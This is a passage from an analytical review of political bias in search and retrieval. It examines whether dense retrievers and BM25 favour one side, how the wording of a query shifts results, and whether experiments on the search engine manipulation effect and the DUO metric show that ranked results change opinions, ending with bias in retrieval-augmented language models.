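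Stronger evidence of literal matching comes from factual questions. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of documents that differed in only one respect. Dense retrievers scored documents higher when they spelled a name the same way as the query, repeated the name, or put the relevant sentence first. They also scored a relevant sentence higher on its own than when unrelated text followed it.

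In a combined test, Fayyaz and colleagues had eight retrieval models rank two documents. One repeated the name from the query but didn't contain the answer, while the other had the answer surrounded by unrelated sentences. The models each ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of 250 cases. The test didn't include political questions, but a slogan that repeats the question could plausibly outrank a careful reply in the same way.

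Word matching can't fully explain the preference for supporting claims. BM25 relies on it entirely, yet only 56% of its hits in the balanced test were supporting claims, compared with 66% for Contriever, which compares embeddings. Embeddings often place a claim close to its denial, but the supporting claim may still be slightly closer to the query, which can be enough to rank it higher. Chen and Choi found that using the supporting or opposing statement as the query moved the results towards that statement, as this explanation predicts.

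### Could training cause the preference?

A preference for supporting claims doesn't seem to require specific training data, since BM25 has it and learns nothing from examples. The two versions of SimCSE found supporting claims almost equally often, 58.8% and 59.2% of the time, even though the supervised version had extra training that might have strengthened a preference for agreement. That training used sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it.

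Zhao and colleagues also tested two sizes of INSTRUCTOR, an embedding model trained on 330 tasks. Supporting claims made up 57% and 56% of the two models' hits, again close to BM25's share. Contriever's 66% suggests that training may affect the size of the preference, but it persists across very different kinds of training.

Training could also teach retrievers to prefer certain kinds of document whatever the question. Developers train most dense retrievers on questions paired with documents that people have marked as relevant. If the marked documents tend to share a style, the retriever may learn to treat that style as a sign of relevance. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, call this preference a relevance prior.

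They first tested an artificial case, adding a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and to 10% of the documents nobody had judged. They then trained two small retrievers on this set. In a new test, where half the relevant documents had the tag, the retrievers were worse at finding the relevant ones without it. BM25 showed no such effect.

They then looked for natural preferences in three strong retrievers, including NV-Embed-v2. For each one, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a document's embedding alone whether it was one of the relevant documents in the training data. The classifiers' scores for new documents correlated at 0.49 to 0.69 between retrievers, so the three models had learned similar preferences. High-scoring documents tended to be broad, self-contained explanations, while low-scoring ones were more often fragments, practical instructions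 or badly formatted pages.

To check whether the preference affects search, Valentini and colleagues matched high-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs with low-scoring ones that were similar in other respects, such as length. A language model wrote queries for each paragraph. The three retrievers ranked the high-scoring paragraphs substantially higher, whereas BM25 showed a much smaller gap. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the paragraphs may have differed in some unmeasured way.

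This preference for polished explanations could produce a political lean even if the retriever doesn't respond to politics. If the case for capitalism appears mostly in textbook-style articles and the case for socialism mostly in forum posts, or the reverse, the retriever would favour the same side on question after question. The study didn't examine political documents, so we don't know whether the two sides differ enough in style for this to matter. A learned preference also can't explain the right-wing lean of BM25's news results, if that lean is real, because BM25 isn't trained.

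The preference for broad explanations can coexist with the preference for short texts that Fayyaz and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Fayyaz and colleagues added unrelated sentences to a relevant one, which diluted the match with the query. Valentini and colleagues compared paragraphs of different kinds. A retriever can prefer a clear introduction to a fragment and still give a lower score to a passage full of digressions.

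Retrievers can also have preferences with no obvious ideological meaning. In another balanced collection, Zhao and colleagues used the supervised version of SimCSE to search for machine-written news from particular countries. About 80% of the top five articles came from the right country when the query named Brazil or Colombia, but only about 20% did when it named France or Guatemala. The Guatemala result contradicts a general preference for Latin America, but testing only Colombia and France might have suggested one. Measuring a lean on only a few political topics can mislead in the same way.

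### How to test current retrievers

Tang and colleagues have already built most of what is needed for a better test of political lean. Their 2026 study covers four recent open embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, as well as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and BM25. Their balanced news collection is about 26 times the size of the one Zhao and colleagues used. For each of the 3,723 pairs of left-worded and right-worded queries, a language model also wrote a neutral query on the same aspect of the story, but the researchers didn't use these neutral queries.

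Running those queries would provide far more than the roughly 150 hits needed to detect a lean as large as BM25's. Comparing the results with BM25's would help show whether training contributes to any lean. An auditor could test whether document style explains the lean by matching left-wing and right-wing articles on length, format and how often they repeat the query's words. If the lean then disappeared, those features would be the likely cause.

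The results above are all averages over many subjects, so none isolates capitalism and socialism. The preference for supporting documents gives no clear prediction for "Does capitalism or socialism serve people better?", because the question names both sides, but it does give one for yes-no versions. If similarity to the query is the cause, "Is capitalism better than socialism?" should bring up more articles for capitalism, and the reverse question should bring up more for socialism. If both questions brought up more articles for the same side, the cause would more likely be the collection or the kinds of document the retriever prefers.

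## Does the wording of the question decide which side appears?

Asking whether socialism is better than capitalism, instead of whether capitalism is better than socialism, only changes the word order. Questions from people with different politics usually differ by more than that. One person may ask whether a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty, and another how many jobs it would eliminate. Tang and colleagues tested how much such differences change the results of five dense retrievers and BM25. The results of all six shifted slightly towards the politics of the query.

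### Paired queries about the same story

The researchers started from 1,000 groups of news articles, each about one story. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, read the centrist article in each group and listed its frames, which are the angles it takes on the story, such as economics, morality or security. For each frame, the model wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might, producing 3,723 pairs. Keeping the frame constant within each pair matters because a left-leaning reader may care more about fairness and a right-leaning one more about costs, and articles about fairness and costs would differ anyway.

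The own-lean gap is the lean of the right-worded query's results minus the lean of the left-worded query's results. It runs from -2 to +2, and would be +2 if each query returned only articles from its own side. Tang and colleagues counted a pair only if both queries returned another article about the same story in the top ten. The table also includes gaps for a set of Reddit questions.

| Retriever | Paired queries, top ten | Reddit questions, top ten | Reddit questions, relevant articles only |
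|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.195 |

All six gaps for the paired queries are statistically significant but tiny. In a list of ten, replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2. A gap of 0.023 therefore amounts to one such replacement in about every nine pairs of lists, and a gap of 0.045 to one in every four or five.

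Individual pairs of queries often have larger gaps than these averages, in both directions. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that the gap for a single pair is typically 0.2 to 0.3 above or below the average. Rewording a query therefore often changes the balance by about one article, but the change is away from the query's side almost as often as towards it. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the right-worded query gets the more right-leaning list in only about 54% to 57% of pairs, excluding ties.

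The researchers also had two language models judge which results were on topic, and measured the lean of only those articles. The gaps rose to between 0.06 and 0.09, mainly because there were fewer articles to count. With about four relevant articles in a list, replacing one changes the lean by 0.5, so even these gaps amount to one replacement in every six to eight pairs.

### Questions from Reddit

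A language model that imitates left-wing and right-wing readers may exaggerate their differences. Tang and colleagues therefore also collected 3,340 questions from two Reddit forums, AskALiberal and AskConservatives. People of any politics can post in either forum, so two language models classified each poster's politics from the text below the question. The researchers kept the 2,552 questions for which both models gave the same label, liberal or conservative, and gave the retrievers only the questions.

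The last column of the table again counts fewer articles, which makes its gaps look much larger than those for the paired queries. Only 40% of the lists contained any relevant article, and those typically contained two. Replacing one of two articles changes the lean by 1, so BM25's gap of 0.195 amounts to about one replacement in every five such lists. Over the full top ten, the dense retrievers' gaps are about as small as for the paired queries.

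Liberals and conservatives on Reddit also ask about different events, so some of the gap may come from the subject of the question rather than its wording. The paired queries avoid this problem but are artificial. In their results section, Tang and colleagues treat the agreement between the two tests as ruling out an artefact of the generated queries, but they concede in their limitations section that it doesn't.

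### Is shared vocabulary the cause?

A retriever might favour the query's side simply because people on that side use the same words. To test this, the researchers scored each word by how much more often it appears in one side's queries than in the other's. They added up the scores of the words in each query and fitted a straight line to the pairs:

gap = a + b × (difference between the two queries' word scores)

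Here a is the gap expected for a pair with no difference in word scores. It would be zero if partisan vocabulary, as scored, explained the whole gap, and would equal the original gap if vocabulary explained none of it. For the Reddit questions, which have no pairs, the researchers made a similar adjustment to the difference between liberals' and conservatives' results, using all top twenty results.

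| Retriever | Paired, original gap | Paired, adjusted | Reddit, original gap | Reddit, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.007 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
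| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.002 (not significant) |

The gap remains in every paired test. The paired gap depends detectably on the word scores only for OpenAI's model, where they account for about a third of it. On Reddit, the gaps for BGE and Qwen3 are no longer distinguishable from zero after adjustment, so differences in vocabulary, or in the subjects the vocabulary reflects, could explain them. The gaps for the other three dense retrievers remain significant on Reddit, although Octen's is not significant when only relevant articles are counted.

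BM25's result undermines the test behind Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the gap reflects more than surface vocabulary. BM25 compares only words, so its entire gap must come from word matching, yet 0.038 of its 0.043 gap remains after the adjustment. The word scores evidently miss most of the vocabulary that matters, so any gap that remains in a dense retriever could also come from words.

Rare words are a likely reason. The scoring method gives low scores to words that are too rare to be statistically reliable, whereas BM25 gives rare words the most weight. Suppose a slogan appears in one right-worded query and only in the right-leaning articles about that story. The slogan would score close to zero but could still change the order of BM25's results.

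In the second test, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell left-worded from right-worded queries by their embeddings. The probes reached an F1 of about 85 out of 100. The researchers also compared the embeddings from each stage of processing with the fixed embeddings of the separate words. In every open model except BGE, most stages contained information about the query's politics that the fixed embeddings lacked.

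Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that the information is available, not that it affects which articles the retriever returns. GPT-5 mini wrote all the queries in this test, so the probes may have partly learned how that model imitates each side. A more direct test would give the retrievers left-wing questions in right-wing vocabulary and the reverse, much as Blair and colleagues separated opinion from wording in their sets of statements.

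### When the query is a claim

Chen and Choi tested a more obvious signal. They took the two-sided questions in their BERDS benchmark and replaced each question with one of its two opposing statements, such as the claim that ChatGPT will do more harm than good. They measured how far the top five Wikipedia passages favoured the supporting side:

preference for support = (p - n) / p

Here p is the percentage of passages that support a "yes" answer to the original question, and n is the percentage that oppose it. For every retriever, the supporting statement raised this figure and the opposing statement lowered it. The same happened on the web collections for every retriever except DPR, which finds few useful passages there.

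Chen and Choi call this "retriever sycophancy", after the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Similarity to the query is enough to explain the retriever's behaviour, without any such tendency.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, partly because the measure isn't symmetrical. Four supporting passages and one opposing passage give +0.75, but one supporting and four opposing give -3. If no passage supports the claim, the formula divides by zero.

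Zhao and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that retrievers respond too little to the perspective specified in a query. In extreme cases, retrievers performed only half as well when the query specified a perspective as when it didn't. Both complaints can be right, because a query's side does affect the results, but much less than its topic does. Results can therefore lean towards the asker's side without being asked to, and still include many documents from the wrong side when the asker requests a particular one.

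### Google and Bing

Commercial search engines also use signals such as popularity, which may weaken the effect of wording. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) compared Republican, Democratic and neutral queries on Google and Bing before the 2024 US election. Republican queries reduced the odds of seeing a left-leaning news source by 12% on Bing, but had no such effect on Google. Democratic queries never reduced the presence of right-leaning sources, and in one set of searches of Google's news block they raised the odds of seeing a right-leaning source by 33%.

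How much the wording matters depends on the engine. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries in Germany, France and the UK. Negative queries about LGBTIQ+ topics changed the political lean of the results only slightly on Google and Bing, but moved it noticeably to the right on two smaller engines, Mojeek and Yandex. Negative queries about individual people moved the results to the left on every engine, because the criticism was aimed at the person and not at LGBTIQ+ people.

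Researchers chose the queries in these audits. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) followed real users instead and found that their party identification had a small and inconsistent relationship with how much partisan news Google showed them. Demographic differences and the content of their queries explained most of that relationship.

### How people phrase political searches

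Every query in Tang and colleagues' pairs takes a side, but real searches may rarely do so. Before two Swiss pension referendums in March 2024, Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues asked 1,100 citizens what they would type to learn more about each proposal (*Google, How Should I Vote?*, 2024). Of the 6,427 usable queries, 89.7% were neutral, and many of these were just the proposal's name. Another 3.9% were meant to find both sides, 3.4% were favourable and 3.0% were unfavourable. People who planned to vote for a proposal were no more likely than its opponents to write favourable queries.

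At these rates, wording would hardly matter on average. Suppose 6.4% of queries took a side, always that of the person who wrote the query, and each had the largest gap found in the paired test. The results for supporters and opponents would then differ by an average of 0.003, or one replaced article in about 70 pairs of lists.

More divisive subjects may be different, and a query can suggest a side without stating an opinion. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search*, asked 227 students at an American university what they would search for after seeing social media posts, most of them about abortion. Students on opposite sides wrote queries that were similar in style and overall meaning but used different words. Google gave them different results, and students who opposed abortion were more likely to see right-leaning news sources. When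 the researchers repeated the searches on a laboratory computer to remove the effect of search history, the students' attitudes still influenced the results through their queries.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found one-sided wording more often than the Swiss study did. They gave each of 768 people one of six topics to search for, and an assistant rated the direction of each search term. The share of terms that were one-sided ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. This criterion is loose, since any rating other than the exact midpoint counted as one-sided. People's beliefs correlated weakly with the direction of their search terms, between 0.13 and 0.24 depending on the topic.

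Beliefs were more strongly associated with wording in one partisan case. Between the 2020 US presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for "Biden win" or "Biden won". The correlation with the Republican vote share was 0.53, measured across states rather than individual voters.

Politics also affects which subjects people look up. In a review of earlier work, Vziatysheva and colleagues found that American Democrats searched more about race and Republicans more about immigration. They also found that explicitly partisan language was very rare and didn't always match the searcher's own politics. *Searching differently?*, a survey of 1,994 Dutch people, found that wording was related to political position in different ways for immigration and climate change.

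Even a search for a politician's name is weak evidence of the searcher's views. In *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors*, Puschmann, Rauxloh and colleagues (2025) combined browsing records and survey answers from 1,863 Germans. Their results suggest that both liking and disliking a politician lead people to search for them.

### When is following the wording a fault?

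Tang and colleagues are concerned that results may systematically confirm what people already believe and so contribute to polarization, though they don't consider tailoring harmful in itself. Their study measures the results, not any effect on readers.

Sometimes people want one-sided results. A student who searches for arguments against raising the minimum wage has asked for one side, and a retriever that returns both is less useful. But someone who asks about "illegal aliens" and someone who asks about "undocumented immigrants" may want the same information, and their different terms are a weak reason to give them news sources with different politics.

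Most of Tang and colleagues' pairs probably fall between these cases. In the minimum-wage example, the left-worded query is about poverty and the right-worded one is about job losses. Articles about job losses are more relevant to the second query, whichever outlet published them, so part of the measured gap may come from ordinary relevance. But the second query is also about whether the job losses would be unfair, and the answer could be no, so results that only agreed with its premise would answer it badly.

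People often search for one side without meaning to. In another of their studies, Leung and Urminsky asked 713 people to write a search about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of. Only 8% reported trying to confirm what they already believed, yet the direction of the queries still correlated with people's beliefs at 0.34. In two further experiments, the researchers, without telling them, gave some participants results for a balanced set of search terms instead of their own. These participants found the results about as useful and relevant as did participants who saw results for their own searches. But the topics were caffeine and the effect of age on thinking, and people searching about abortion might be less willing to accept results they hadn't asked for.

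## Do one-sided results change people's minds?

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that undecided voters move towards the candidate whom search results favour. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. Their paper describes five experiments with 4,556 people. Epstein reprints it in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate committee.

### The same pages in a different order

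The first three experiments each recruited 102 people from the San Diego area and asked them about an election that few of them knew about, the 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott to lead Australia. Participants read short biographies and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six at a time, and stated their choice again.

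Everyone had access to the same 30 pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, a second group saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result favouring the other candidate into fourth or third place. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 Americans online. The fifth took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided voters and one group for each of the three main candidates.

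*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same procedure for three other questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The study included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the subject. The table counts only people who saw a one-sided order.

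| Experiment | People | Chose the favoured side before | After | Growth | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
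| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

The researchers report the percentage growth in the favoured side's support, which is larger than the net share of people who moved. In the American online experiment, support for the favoured candidate grew by 37.1%, a net shift of 260 people out of 1,400, or 18.6%. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 study from the same group, summarises the 2015 experiments as shifting between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. But the net shift in India was 3.6%, and the 80% is the growth in support among moderate Republicans alone.

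The Indian experiment is the closest to a real search before an election. Its participants had been hearing about the candidates for weeks and rated their familiarity with them at 7.7 to 8.5 out of 10, compared with 1.9 in the American online experiment. Its smaller shift suggests that search results have less influence on people who already know something about the choice.

Epstein and Robertson nevertheless argue that growth of at least 20% should be fairly easy to achieve in real elections. They point out that growth in India rises from 10.6% to 19.8% when the 56 people with "oppositional responses" are excluded. The published counts match the 19.8% exactly if those 56 were the people who abandoned the favoured candidate. In that case, 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, and the higher figure leaves out the second group. If 56 people had moved in each direction,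 so that the rankings had no net effect, the same method would still have given growth of 8.3%.

### Warnings and alternated results

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports the same effect with a different election. Its three experiments had 3,600 participants in 39 countries and used web pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main rivals in Britain's 2015 election. Without a warning, support for the favoured candidate grew by 39.0%. The growth fell to 22.1% with a banner that named the favoured candidate, and to 13.8% when every result also had a label showing whom it favoured. People who saw the warnings also spent more of their time on lower-ranked results.

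The researchers concluded that only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect completely. This follows almost by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate whose support could grow.

Noticing the bias didn't protect people unless there was a warning. In the 2015 American online experiment, support grew by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and by 36.3% among the rest, and the 2017 study found the same pattern. Epstein and Robertson suggest people may trust search rankings so much that they take the bias as a sign that the favoured candidate is better. Alternatively, people who read more may be more likely both to notice the bias and to change their minds.

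All these experiments come from Epstein's institute and use similar mock search engines, so they are not independent replications. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports that other researchers have found similar shifts for medical treatments and vaccination. It also notes that the first page of results in the earlier studies mostly supported one side, so people might have changed their minds either because they gave more weight to the top results or because they read more from that side.

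### Is it the order or what people read?

To separate these explanations, Draws and colleagues showed 364 people a single page of ten results, with five on each side. Each person had a mild opinion on the topic they were shown. There were five topics, including zoos and bottled water, but 209 people were asked whether obesity is a disease. Participants had to spend at least two minutes with the results. Some saw the two sides well mixed, some saw a moderately one-sided order, and some saw all five results for one side before any for the other.

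Draws and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people's opinions changed (p = 0.19, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 19% of the time). In a second analysis, the data were 8.6 times as likely if the order had no effect as if it had one. They concluded that order effects may not explain the search engine manipulation effect.

But this test was poorly suited to finding such an effect because it used the absolute change in opinion, which treats moves towards and away from the favoured side as the same. The average absolute change was about one point on a seven-point scale, so opinions moved a good deal in both directions whatever the order. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, roughly what the study found, and a one-sided order shifted their average by a third of a point, the average absolute change would rise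 by only about 0.03 points, far too little to detect with 120 people per group.

The Draws dissertation also gives the results by direction. Positive numbers mean that people became more supportive.

| Order of the ten results | Supporting share of opened results, supporters first | Supporting share, opponents first | Opinion change, supporters first | Opinion change, opponents first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
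| Well mixed | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderately one-sided | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| One side entirely first | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

In the most one-sided condition, the two groups ended up 0.67 points further apart than they began (p = 0.01). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test with the same p-value, but the difference grows steadily as the lists become more one-sided. This pattern looks very much like a search engine manipulation effect.

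The likely reason is that people mostly opened results near the top, so they read more from the side that came first. People who opened a higher share of supporting results tended to become more supportive, with a correlation of 0.34. Their initial opinions didn't predict which side they opened, so confirmation bias doesn't seem to explain the correlation. But participants chose what to open, so the correlation doesn't prove that reading caused the change.

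Seventy-seven participants opened equal numbers of results from each side. If people gave extra weight to the top results, these participants should also have moved towards the side that came first, but they didn't. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point. The evidence suggests that the direct cause is which results people read rather than the order they appear in, but order still matters because it affects what people read.

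Adding a direct answer above the results may lead people to read less without making them harder to influence. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, compared biased lists of results with and without an answer box. In the first experiment, support for the favoured candidate grew by 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but people who saw the box opened 21% fewer results. Both groups saw a list, so the experiment doesn't compare a language model's answer on its own with an ordinary page of results.

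### The test of DUO

Ziems and colleagues tested whether DUO scores predict changes in opinion. They recruited American adults online and showed each one a question and a position on it, for example that anarchism is a viable alternative to the coercive power of the state. Participants rated their agreement with the position from −3 to +3, then saw up to ten results, ordered to give either the highest or the lowest possible DUO. Afterward they wrote a summary of their opinion, quoting evidence, and rated their agreement again.

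The researchers analysed the ratings with a regression, which finds the numbers that make a formula fit the data as closely as possible:

final opinion = β0 + β1 × initial opinion + β2 × signed DUO + error

Signed DUO is 0 for the most balanced order, +1 for the most one-sided order in favour of the position, and −1 for the most one-sided order against it. β1 measures how closely people's final opinions followed their initial ones. β2 is the expected difference in final opinion between two people who started with the same opinion, if one saw the most balanced order and the other saw the most one-sided order in favour of the position. If DUO is unrelated to changes of opinion, β2 is zero.

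The table gives all the main results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values. They show roughly which values of β2 are compatible with the data.

| Articles | Participants | Number | β2 | Range | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | All | 200 | 0.059 | −0.22 to 0.33 | 0.673 |
| Generated | Opened an article | 19 | 0.255 | −0.67 to 1.18 | 0.566 |
| Web pages | All | 225 | 0.140 | −0.10 to 0.38 | 0.253 |
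| Web pages | Opened an article | 99 | 0.392 | 0.03 to 0.76 | 0.036 |
| Both | Opened an article | 118 | 0.365 | 0.03 to 0.70 | 0.032 |

The effect was not significant across all participants for either kind of article. It was significant only among people who opened at least one article, and only for web pages or for both collections combined. Ziems and colleagues conclude that DUO helps predict the search engine manipulation effect when people click, and that this makes the score psychologically valid.

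The main problem is that people decided whether to click after they had seen the ranking. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the people who click on one list may differ from those who click on another. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people see a list for a position and another 100 see a list against it. In each group, half would become one point more supportive and half one point less supportive, whatever they read. People are more likely to click when the top titles match the direction in which their opinion is moving, so 40 of the 50 people moving towards the list's side click, but only 20 of the other 50 do. Among those who click, the average opinion moves a third of a point towards the side the list favours, which is close to the published 0.392 even though the lists had no effect on anyone's opinion.

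The subgroup of people who clicked is also small, the range for its estimate extends almost to zero, and the paper doesn't mention any plan to analyse it separately. The published figures imply that β2 was about −0.06 for people who saw web pages and clicked on nothing. The difference in β2 between the two groups would have a p-value of about 0.07, so even the claim that clicking matters isn't firmly established.

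The paper also reports an effect size above 0.48 for the result. This figure is R², the share of the variation in final opinions that the whole formula explains, and most of it comes from people's initial opinions. For the 99 people who opened a web page, R² is 0.489. The published p-value implies that initial opinion alone accounts for about 0.465 and that DUO adds only about 0.024.

It also isn't clear how one-sided the lists were, because the ranking with the highest DUO can begin with neutral pages. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched the sign of DUO to the position that participants rated, and its printed formula for DUO is faulty. The researchers may have matched them correctly in their code, but readers can't check this from the paper.

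### The case for the DUO result

The best argument for looking at people who clicked is that an article can't persuade someone who never opens it. Only 10% of the participants who saw generated articles opened one, compared with 44% of those who saw web pages, so including everyone dilutes any effect of reading. β2 is also positive in all five rows of the table and larger among people who clicked, as we would expect if reading changes opinions.

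Ziems and colleagues also recalculated DUO for the same participants with three embedding models. They argue that DUO should predict opinions only if the embedding model can tell the two sides apart, and the results for the 99 participants who opened a web page are consistent with this.

| Embedding model | Generated articles on the right side | β2 | p | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clip-ViT-B-32-multilingual-v1 | 73% | −0.294 | 0.176 | 0.475 |
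| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 84% | 0.394 | 0.036 | 0.489 |
| sentence-t5-xl | 95% | 0.527 | 0.022 | 0.493 |

The paper calls these replications, but they reanalyse data from the same 99 people. If those people clicked for reasons that distort the result, a better embedding model won't fix it. The researchers also tried counting only every second rank when calculating DUO. They report that every version with the two better models was significant, but sentence-t5-xl gives a p-value of 0.051 for the two collections combined. The paper's main results match those for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, not those for the more accurate model that the researchers used to audit search systems.

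Draws and colleagues' study provides more useful support because it involved different people. When all of one side's results came first, opinions moved about a third of a point in each direction, similar to the 0.39 in the DUO study. Nearly all of their participants opened at least one result, so leaving out the few who didn't could hardly have produced the difference. A new test of DUO could require every participant to open an article and include all of them in the analysis. Without that requirement, reliably detecting an effect as small as the 0.140 found for web pages would take about 1,350 people.

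The DUO result, even if correct, compares only the most balanced and most one-sided orders. The seven open search systems in the audit differed by at most 0.05 in DUO on generated articles. If a full point of DUO shifts opinion by 0.39 points, that difference would change a reader's opinion by about 0.02 points on the seven-point scale.

### How much could one search change?

The most one-sided order of results might move a mild opinion by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale when someone opens a few articles. Real pages are usually less one-sided. On the Google and Bing news pages that Gezici and colleagues examined, the imbalance between supporting and opposing results averaged about 0.24, where 1 means that every result takes the same side.

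The Draws study allows a rough estimate of such a page's effect. On that scale, the balance of the results people opened differed by 0.84 between the two most one-sided conditions, and their opinion changes differed by 0.67. If the relationship is proportional and people open a typical selection of the results, an imbalance of 0.24 would move opinion by about 0.2 points, equivalent to one reader in five moving one step on the scale. The effect would be smaller for people with strong opinions and for those who read only the titles.

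The same calculation suggests that query wording has very little effect on readers' opinions in a single search. The largest average own-lean gap Tang and colleagues found for their paired queries over a full top ten was 0.045. Even if an outlet's politics fully determined what its articles argued, a gap of that size would separate the two readers' opinions by only about 0.04 points.

Small shifts can still matter in a close election. Epstein and Robertson estimate that rankings could decide elections with margins of up to 1.2 percentage points, assuming that 60% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and support for the favoured candidate grows by 20%. If support instead shifts by the 3.6 points they measured in India, the margin would change by at most 0.4 points. That is still more than the 0.24% margin they give for the Australian election used in their experiments. But every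 undecided voter online would have to see results that strongly favour the same candidate, and the effect would have to last until election day.

None of these experiments measured how long the changes lasted. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that such changes sometimes fade within hours, but expect repeated exposure to strengthen them. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 study, reports that repeatedly seeing similarly biased content can cause increasingly large shifts. Results that consistently favour one side could therefore have more influence over months than a single search suggests, while the effects of results that alternate between sides might largely cancel out.

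## What happens when a language model reads the results and writes the answer?

Someone looking at ten links can see from the titles that other views exist, and can open any of the links. A language model that answers from search results typically reads only the top few documents, and the user sees a single text. In the toy example with six essays, a difference of about 0.04 in similarity put all three pro-capitalism essays first. The full list still included the case for socialism, but a model that read only the top three essays would miss it.

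The model can also weaken the retriever's influence, because it learned about capitalism and socialism in training. It might add arguments missing from the documents, or produce an answer that reflects its own bias instead of the documents. The retriever's influence therefore depends on how closely the answers follow the documents, which Kim and colleagues set out to measure.

### One scale for every part of the system

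Six language models had to answer 200 political questions by choosing between a liberal and a conservative statement. On the minimum wage, one statement was that an increase would improve living standards for low-income workers, and the other was that it would eliminate jobs and hurt small businesses. Each model chose first without any documents and then again after reading the top document from a retriever.

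Every part of the system gets the same kind of score, the conservative share minus the liberal share, from −1 (always liberal) to +1 (always conservative). For the corpus, the score counts all documents, and for the retriever, the top document for each question. The model's own bias comes from its answers without documents, and the system's bias from its answers with them. Kim and colleagues relate these scores in one equation:

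system bias = s × retriever bias + model bias + ε

Here s is the sensitivity, which is 1 if the answers shift as much as the documents do and 0 if the documents make no difference. The last term, ε, is the remainder, which the paper calls noise.

The original retriever, GTE-base, had a bias of −0.43 in this collection. The table gives the political results. The sensitivities and the figures for a neutral retriever are rough estimates from a straight line through two published points for each model.

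| Model | Bias without documents | With the original retriever | Estimated sensitivity | Estimate with a neutral retriever | Retriever bias that brings the system to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.60 | −0.24 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.93 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 1.00 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.29 | −0.13 | +0.43 |
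| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.54 | −0.29 | +0.53 |

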